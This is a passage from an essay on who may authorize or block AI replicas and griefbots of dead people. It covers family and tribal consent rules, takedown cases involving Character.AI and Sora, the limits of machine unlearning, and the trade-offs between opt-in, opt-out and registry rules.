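A revised model law of 2006, which most states have adopted, gives a lone objector less power. One child can consent alone unless she knows that another child objects, in which case a majority of the children who are "reasonably available" must agree. In the version published by the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, children are reasonably available if the organ bank can contact them without undue effort and they are willing and able to act in time. The dead person's own decision takes precedence over the family's. New York law, as quoted in a 2009 state bill, does not let relatives cancel a donation the person authorized unless they show that she revoked it.

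The majority rule makes sense for organs because doctors can use them only for a short time and a stranger may die waiting. Neither reason applies to a replica, which a company can build just as well in ten years. So the older rule, under which one objection from a relative of the same rank is enough to block a donation, is a better model for a public replica. Both rules also rightly bar relatives from consenting if they know the dead person refused, whereas California lets heirs license a replica the dead person would have hated.

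### What changes when anyone can make a copy

Museums and hospitals have to rank claimants because a skeleton can lie in only one grave and a kidney can go to only one patient. A model can be copied, so Mara's husband and her sister could each have one without depriving the other.

Rival accounts of the same person are often harmless and sometimes useful. Both families can publish books and films about Crazy Horse, and the audience can compare them because it knows who made each one. Private griefbots can coexist for much the same reason. If the daughter's version of Mara is gentle and the son's is sarcastic, both children know who wrote each description.

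Rival replicas in public are much harder to tolerate, because the dead person seems to contradict himself. If both families that claim Crazy Horse built avatars, one would tell museum visitors that he was Minneconjou, and the other that he was Oglala and that the first family were impostors. Allowing both avatars would be fair to the families, but it wouldn't help visitors work out which account is true.

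Letting each claimant have its own model cannot resolve a dispute over a secret. If a cousin licenses a model that tells a story meant only for initiated people, the secret is disclosed even if the elders build another model that leaves it out. The same problem arises when relatives must not hear a dead person's voice during mourning. In these cases, only a shared veto works, where each claimant with a stake in the material can stop its use.

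A shared veto lets one estranged relative block something everyone else wants, and this becomes more likely as more people hold the veto. Claimants should therefore have a veto only if the model would use their own material or authority, and only over that part of the model. The Ganalbingu practice limits this problem differently, by requiring unanimity only for uses such as mass production.

The public mostly claims a right to speak about the dead person. Historians may write about Mara, and a newspaper may report that her family and her people disagree about her. The malt liquor ruling shows that American courts may protect even a use of a dead person's name that many people find offensive. But that ruling limited what the government could ban. It did not oblige anyone to supply material, and press freedom does not entitle a company to Mara's tapes.

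### Mara's husband and her council

Suppose for now that Mara's silence is no obstacle, and the only question is whether her husband or the council prevails. None of the rules was written for this case, and applying them by analogy produces conflicting answers.

| Rule | Who would decide | Effect of the council's refusal |
|---|---|---|
| California publicity rights | Her husband and at least one child | None |
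| Organ donation, 1968 version | Her husband, unless he knew she objected | None |
| Repatriation of human remains | Her children, then the tribe | None if a child makes a claim |
| Repatriation of cultural patrimony | The tribe | Stops the project |
| *Bulun Bulun* | Whoever holds her rights, with duties to the people | The people could sue over a misuse of the stories |

The answers conflict partly because the company is asking for several things at once. Mara's voice, face and private life are most like human remains, which the repatriation rules give to the family before the tribe. The restricted stories are most like cultural patrimony. If no individual can give them away, her husband can't license them, and Mara couldn't have either.

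Her letters, her recipes and her account of how she met her husband are private memories. A people's right to govern its knowledge does not extend to these, so the council has no good reason to block their use. If her family agrees, her husband can have a private griefbot based on this material. The restricted stories must stay out of it, even if the family wants them included.

Mara may also have told some of her people's stories openly, perhaps to schoolchildren. Playing her recording of such a story to a grandchild is like printing the painting in an art book, and probably needs no new permission from the council. A public exhibit that retells the story in new words and presents Mara as a storyteller of her people is more like copying the painting onto the fabric, and would need both her family and the council to agree.

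Under this division, her husband gets a smaller version of what he wanted, and the council keeps control of the stories it refused to share. The company loses most if the exhibit was the product it hoped to sell.

Dividing the material is difficult because someone has to listen to the tapes to sort them, and under the rules of Mara's people, her husband, an archivist or a company engineer may not be allowed to hear some of them. The repatriation rules treat a tribe's traditional knowledge as expert opinion and require museums to defer to it. The council could similarly appoint a listener, who should be a woman if the stories belong to women, and the others would accept the listener's word on which tapes are restricted without being told why. The council might claim too much, which would be a real loss to the family, but a limited one, because they would still have everything Mara wrote and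 said to them.

Some recordings can't be divided into private and collective parts. Mara may describe the winter when her grandmother taught her a ceremony, and although the memory is hers, the ceremony is not. Bulun Bulun told the Australian court that his painting was not separate from his rights in his land, while the judge noted that Australian law treats ownership of land and of art as separate. Asking Mara's people to divide her life this way may impose a similarly foreign distinction on them. While the claimants disagree about such a recording, it should stay out of the model, just as a museum must wait when it can't choose between rival claims.

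Even if the restricted tapes are left out, the griefbot may still discuss their subjects. The language model behind it may have learned a restricted story from an old book, or it may invent one when a grandchild asks. An invented sacred story in the voice of a well-known storyteller could do as much damage as a real one. The griefbot would have to decline such requests, and someone would have to test whether it does.

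Her husband and the council could still agree, for example, to limit a public exhibit to the open stories, share the income and let either side withdraw. But they can only give up their own objections. The exhibit would still attribute new first-person statements to a woman who never agreed to it, and neither marriage nor a seat on the council gives anyone the power to agree for her.

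## How can someone with a valid objection stop a model?

Suppose the company puts a model online that speaks as Mara and includes the restricted stories, and her people's council has every right to object. The council first has to learn that the model exists. Then it has to find out who runs it, convince that company, and hope that the company can still undo what it did. A valid objection can fail at any of these steps, often for reasons unrelated to its merits.

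### What an outsider can find out

Shi and DiFranzo's audit of 93 products gives some idea of how hard the early steps are. They read landing pages, terms of service, help pages and app-store listings, but opened no accounts and sent no complaints. Of the products, 53 concern dead people (24 of these are static memorial pages), 17 concern pets, and 23 are general tools that can copy a voice or personality. Shi and DiFranzo called information "thin" if it was missing, vague, generic or available only by asking the company.

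| Thin information about | All 93 products | The 53 for dead people | The 73 coded with more confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent or authority | 82 | 51 | 64 |
| Objecting | 82 | 49 | 62 |
| Deleting or exporting data | 77 | 45 | 58 |
| Where the words come from | 44 | 19 | 34 |

In 53 of the 93 products, the uploader's word was the only assurance that the person represented had agreed. Another 12 left the matter unclear. Only 14 had the person record or create the material, 11 described an identity check, and three relied on a business contract.

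One person did nearly all the coding, mostly from English-language pages, so nobody knows how often a second reader would have disagreed, but dropping the 20 least certain products hardly changes the proportions. The more important judgment was to treat a generic reporting form as thin information about how to object. Eighteen products offered no visible way to object, 12 gave only an email address and 52 had a form. If a form were enough, the total would fall from 82 to 30. Shi and DiFranzo have good reason to be strict, because such a form rarely explains who may complain, what they must prove or whether anything happens while a complaint is pending. Still, a company may act on complaints sent through a vague form or ignore those sent through a clear one. Public pages can't show how companies respond, so it helps to look at real complaints.

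### A schoolgirl on Character.AI

Jennifer Ann Crecente was 18 when her ex-boyfriend shot her in Austin, Texas, in 2006. On 2 October 2024 her father, Drew, received a Google alert for her name. It led him to a chatbot with Jennifer's full name and yearbook photo on Character.AI, a site where users could build and share chatbots. The profile called her an expert in video games and journalism. That described her uncle Brian, who founded the games site Kotaku, rather than Jennifer, so her father suspected that a program had mixed up the two.

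Drew Crecente emailed the company immediately, according to The Washington Post's *His daughter was murdered. Then she reappeared as an AI chatbot* (2024), and Brian posted about the chatbot on X. The company replied to Brian's post the same day, saying it was deleting the character. By then the character had received 69 inquiries from users, the Daily Dot reported.

The removal was quick, and Crecente did not need to prove that he held any right in his daughter's name. The company relied on its own rule against impersonating people. Jennifer's mother, who is divorced from him and runs a separate charity in their daughter's memory, didn't have to sign anything either. Shares and majorities, which matter when heirs license a replica in California, played no part.

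But Crecente had advantages that most families lack. He kept the alert because he runs a nonprofit in Jennifer's name, and his brother is a journalist with a following. The company announced the deletion to his brother, so the case doesn't show how quickly it would have answered an email from an unknown father. Jen Caltrider, a privacy researcher at the Mozilla Foundation, objected that Character.AI banned such chatbots but left them up until someone they hurt complained. Crecente also demanded that the company block new characters based on Jennifer, but the Daily Dot could not find out how it would do that.

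### A singer's father and the short-video platforms

The Chinese singer and actor Qiao Renliang killed himself in 2016. In March 2024, strangers posted AI videos of him greeting his fans. His father learned of them from a relative and told reporters that the family had known nothing about them and that the platform should take them down, according to Shine's *Growing controversy of reviving celebrities with AI*. He also called for regulation of people who "resurrect" the dead without their families' permission, according to Lu's *Father of dead China singer blasts blogger's digital version of late son*.

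Within about a week of the father's interview, the videos of his son had come down. Shine still found many similar videos on a short-video platform, and makers were charging 80 to 600 yuan per video. Shi and DiFranzo distinguish the father's request from its result because they could not confirm that the removal covered whole platforms or that nobody uploaded the clips again.

The father got results through the press. China's Civil Code would probably have supported a lawsuit, but he would have had to identify the makers and sue each one, while a platform could remove a clip the same day. A lawsuit is more practical against an established business, which is easier to find and has something to lose. In October 2025 a Chinese tea company faced a legal dispute after using AI to make a dead tea expert appear to endorse it without the family's full consent, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated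 Video of Deceased Tea Expert Sparks Legal and Ethical Controversy* (2025).

China has since released draft rules on "digital virtual persons". Under one provision, as CGTN (2026) describes it, services should not infringe the privacy of the dead without their relatives' knowledge. If "knowledge" means what it appears to, a company could comply by telling the family. Telling Qiao's father in advance would have spared him a shock but would not have let him refuse.

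### Sora and the estates

OpenAI released Sora 2, a video generator with its own social app, on 30 September 2025. Living people could decide whether others might use their likeness, but the app allowed videos of dead people by default. Within a week Robin Williams's daughter Zelda was asking the public to stop sending her AI videos of her father. George Carlin's daughter Kelly said she was getting emails about such videos of hers every day, and called it "overwhelming, and depressing". Axios' *OpenAI's Sora deepfakes of Robin Williams, George Carlin spark outrage* (2025) reported that OpenAI responded by letting representatives or owners of the estate of someone "recently deceased" ask it not to use the person's likeness, though the company did not define "recently".

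That rule may not have helped Zelda Williams, who had complained. Her father had put his publicity rights in a trust for the benefit of the Windfall Foundation, so the charity was better placed than she was to make the request. She had also addressed the people making the videos, and OpenAI's rule gave her no power over them. A child who objects may not hold the estate's rights, and OpenAI's procedure provided only for the estate.

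Martin Luther King Jr.'s estate had much more success. Users had made videos of King stealing from a grocery store and saying racist things. His daughter Bernice King asked people to stop, and the estate complained. On 16 October, 16 days after the launch, OpenAI and the estate jointly announced that the company was blocking videos of him, as Michigan Public's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'* (2025) reports. Few families could get talks like those that preceded the decision, which, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Halts Sora MLK Videos*, included Bernice King, the businessman John Hope Bryant and a group called the AI Ethics Council.

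In the same statement, OpenAI said that public figures and their families should ultimately control how others use their likeness, but cited "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures. King died in 1968, so OpenAI had in effect dropped the word "recently". Families still had to come forward. The A.V. Club's *You can't make "disrespectful" videos of Martin Luther King Jr. in Sora* quotes an anonymous talent-agency executive who said there was no formal process and that attempts had been "slow and cumbersome". Malcolm X's daughter, Ilyasah Shabazz, who had seen a video of her father wrestling King, asked why developers didn't show the care they would want for their own families. Engadget's *OpenAI suspends Sora depictions of Martin Luther King Jr* quotes her criticism but mentions no block on videos of Malcolm X.

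Living performers got a better rule four days later, when OpenAI, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the actor Bryan Cranston, whose likeness users had copied without permission, issued another joint statement, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025). The union's president, Sean Astin, welcomed OpenAI's commitment to an opt-in policy. No Film School's *Sora 2 Bans Celebrity Deepfakes After SAG, Bryan Cranston Complaints* reports that users could apparently still generate Elvis Presley and other dead stars. OpenAI later required anyone uploading a photo of a person to attest that the person had consented, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content*. Nobody can truthfully attest to that for a dead person who left no instructions, and the requirement still relies on the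 uploader's word, like the 53 products in the audit.

Most of this policy applied to Sora, which OpenAI has since discontinued. OpenAI announced the closure on 24 March 2026, according to AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026). It shut the app and website on 26 April, said outside developers would lose access on 24 September, and said it would permanently delete users' Sora data after any final chance to export it, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. OpenAI can delete its own copies, but users had already spread the King videos across other social networks. *Why OpenAI killed Sora* (Field, 2026) covered the closure for The Verge, and critics complained that the victims of "reverberating" harms still had no redress.

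Sora may also come back. In October 2026 OpenAI was negotiating to hand it to a startup founded by the Hollywood producer Jeffrey Katzenberg and others, which would sell it to filmmakers. The parties had not agreed terms, and it was unclear whether the startup would receive the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make the model work, according to 杨 (2026), in *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora*. The estates made their requests to OpenAI, so unless the startup takes on OpenAI's list of blocked people along with the software, the King estate may have to repeat its request to the new company.

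OpenAI still makes pictures of people. Its *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) advertises a model that is better at preserving the subjects of reference photos, and says people create more than 3 billion images a week with the company's image tools. Neither families nor staff can check that many images.

### Standing without an equal veto

Shi and DiFranzo propose "relational authority" as an answer to such problems. They argue that a single act of consent can't permanently settle who may control a replica, because the model, its owner and its audience all change. They hold that authority is spread across "people, records, providers, and audiences", and that outsiders should be able to trace it each time something changes. Mara might let her daughter keep a private griefbot. If the daughter then leaves it to a cousin, who puts it online, Mara's permission no longer covers its use, and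 people who had no reason to care about the griefbot when it was private now do.

Under this proposal, every provider would record who made a replica and on what basis before it speaks, and that record would stay with any copy. Anyone affected could object. The provider would publish what evidence it needs, whether it pauses the replica during a review, who decides, and whether the objector can appeal. It could remove one photograph or suspend a cloned voice without deleting the whole memorial.

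This is a good account of what goes wrong over time, and such a procedure would have helped Zelda Williams and Kelly Carlin. Requiring disputed material to be preserved is also sensible, because a grieving father who wants it gone immediately may need it for a lawsuit.

The word "authority" is less helpful. A stranger upset by a video has a reason to complain, but that doesn't give them a share in authorizing what the dead person says. Spreading authority so widely also makes it easier for a company to claim that somebody gave it some.

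More seriously, Shi and DiFranzo reject an *equal* veto without saying whose objection should count for more. That would leave the decision to the company, which earns money by keeping the replica running. When Jennifer Crecente's father objected to the chatbot of her, he needed more than a right to a hearing, and he got more. Nobody had an interest in that chatbot that could outweigh his objection. Spitale and Germani suggest a family veto over what a bot says, which would be stronger, but it would let one relative silence another and would give a people's council no veto.

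The proposal needs two additions. A company should pause a public replica as soon as someone with a plausible connection objects, so that the company no longer benefits from delay, and claimants should keep their veto over any part that uses their own material. Other objections can go through the review that Shi and DiFranzo describe. It is an open question whether providers would run such reviews honestly, and Shi and DiFranzo say the effects of their controls still need testing.

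### What removal can reach

A company that agrees with an objection may still be unable to undo everything. How much it can undo depends on which part of the system holds the voice, the words or the personality.

| What exists | Who can remove it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Posted video | The platform | Downloads, and the tool that made the video |
| Hosted persona | The chatbot company | The photo and description, which anyone can enter again |
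| Voice clone | Whoever holds the voice profile | Any recording of the voice |
| Fine-tuned model | Its developer | Copies the developer has shared, and the texts |
| Base model | Its developer, by retraining | Older versions, and whatever users type in |
| Open weights | Nobody, after release | Every downloaded copy |

Platforms can block reposts of a known video by comparing its digital fingerprint with those of new uploads, but this doesn't catch a new clip of the same person. A filter on names catches more, though users can get around it by misspelling the name or describing the person instead, and it may block a living namesake. That was the difficulty with Crecente's demand. Deleting a persona doesn't change the general model behind it.

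A company can delete a cloned voice, but anyone with a short recording can make another. Some voice services won't clone a voice until the speaker records a statement of consent. A dead person can't record one, so the requirement works as an opt-in rule, and nobody has to complain to enforce it.

The company that supplies the underlying model can also cut off access. OpenAI did this to Project December, which used GPT-3, over chatbots that imitated real people without their consent, as Spitale and Germani recount. The site later switched to its own models and still charges a small fee to simulate the dead. Pressure on a supplier therefore delays a determined operator and may stop a casual one.

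Removing something a model learned in training is much harder. The reliable method is to retrain the model without the disputed text, which is affordable for a small fine-tuned model but extremely expensive for a large one. *Machine unlearning* is a set of cheaper methods, most of which train the existing model a little further so that it stops reproducing the text but keeps its other abilities.

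These methods can make a model stop answering questions about a text, but the knowledge often remains. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested models after unlearning, then rounded off the models' internal numbers, which people routinely do so that a model will run on smaller computers. With unlearning methods designed to preserve general abilities, the models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, and 83% after rounding. Unlearning had changed the numbers so slightly that rounding often erased the change.

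Leaving text out of the training data works better than trying to make a model unlearn it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered out information about biological weapons before training. The models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on that information, far more than models that had only undergone unlearning. But they could still use the information when a user included it in the prompt. Likewise, a model trained without Mara's letters can imitate her once her daughter pastes them into the chat.

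The two experiments concern facts, and a manner of speaking may be harder still to define and remove. Even perfect unlearning would not stop a chatbot from impersonating Mara from a short description. Unlearning would help most where the text itself is the problem, as with restricted stories. If the exhibit searches an archive of her tapes, an engineer can remove a story by deleting its file. If the company has trained the model on the tapes, it may have to discard that version of the model. Before any tapes leave the university, the council should therefore ask which design the company plans to use.

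### Who has to do the work?

Companies can choose among several rules for replicas of the dead, and the rules differ mostly in who must act and what happens if nobody does.

| Rule | Who has to act | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | Whoever wants the replica | The company makes no replica |
| Opt-out | The estate, once for each company | The company may make one |
| Registry of refusals | The person or family, once; then every company checks | The company may make one |
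| Notice-and-takedown | Whoever finds each item | The item stays up |

Suppose Drew Crecente wants to keep his daughter Jennifer out of the 53 audited products that represent dead people. Under an opt-out rule, he has to write to 53 companies and watch for new ones. Only four of the 53 publish more than minimal information on how to object. Under notice-and-takedown, he also has to search each site repeatedly. With a registry, he files one objection. Under an opt-in rule, he doesn't have to do anything, because Jennifer never agreed to be included.

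Companies prefer rules that leave the searching to families, and the law often lets them. A platform faces "little legal downside" in waiting until someone complains, according to the longer NPR report carried by The Public's Radio. California's minimum damages for unauthorized replicas may change that for a film studio, but a schoolgirl's family can rarely claim them. The harm also continues while a platform waits. *Forgiveness Before Permission*, a post from the University of Miami's law review, argues that OpenAI made its offer to the estates after most of the damage to King had been done.

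The burden should fall on the company, which knows what it offers and can build one check for everybody. But a strict opt-in rule would prevent replicas of nearly everyone who died before about 2020, including people whom historians and satirists have good reason to portray. Opt-in is the right rule for private people and for those who died recently. For King or Elvis Presley, an opt-out that works may be enough, provided that one request covers all of a company's products and binds any later buyer.

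A registry of refusals seems a reasonable compromise for people who can sign up while they are alive. It would do little for those already dead unless relatives could register them, and someone would have to decide which relatives qualify. A list of names would also miss a user who uploads a photograph instead of typing a name. To catch such uses, the registry would need to store faces and voices, which would require people to submit the very likeness they want companies to leave alone.

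### The case against easy takedown

If objecting becomes easy, people will object to things they have no right to stop. Under a 1998 American copyright statute, platforms avoid liability by promptly removing material when someone complains that it infringes, so they tend to remove it before checking the complaint. In 2007 a music company had YouTube take down a mother's 29-second home video of her toddler dancing to a Prince song. YouTube restored it after she objected. She also sued, and a federal appeals court later held that copyright owners must consider fair use before sending takedown notices.

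Replicas of the dead would invite similar complaints. A politician's grandchildren might call a satire disrespectful. A violent man's estate could use the procedure against a daughter who plays an AI reading of his real letters to show what he was like. The two families that claim Crazy Horse could each have the other's film removed. A platform has no simple way to verify an email from "the son of the deceased." But it would be cruel to make a real son provide a death certificate and proof of descent before the platform removes anything.

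These are reasons to limit what people can have taken down as well as who may ask. A rule that covers only replicas and first-person speech attributed to someone would not affect obituaries, novels or a daughter's own account of her father. The maker should be able to reply and get the material restored, and a person who lies in a complaint should pay for the damage. A right of reply with a short deadline would also answer part of the Electronic Frontier Foundation's objection to the NO FAKES Act.

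The deadlines should also depend on how much harm a mistaken suspension would do. If Character.AI had suspended Jennifer Crecente's chatbot by mistake, a few users would have been unable to chat with it about video games. Suspending a satirical video of a dead president for the two weeks before an election could have the same effect as deleting it. A platform can fairly suspend a private person's replica on a relative's word and check the details afterwards. When a replica shows a public figure and comments on public affairs, the platform should label the video, leave it up and decide within a day or two.
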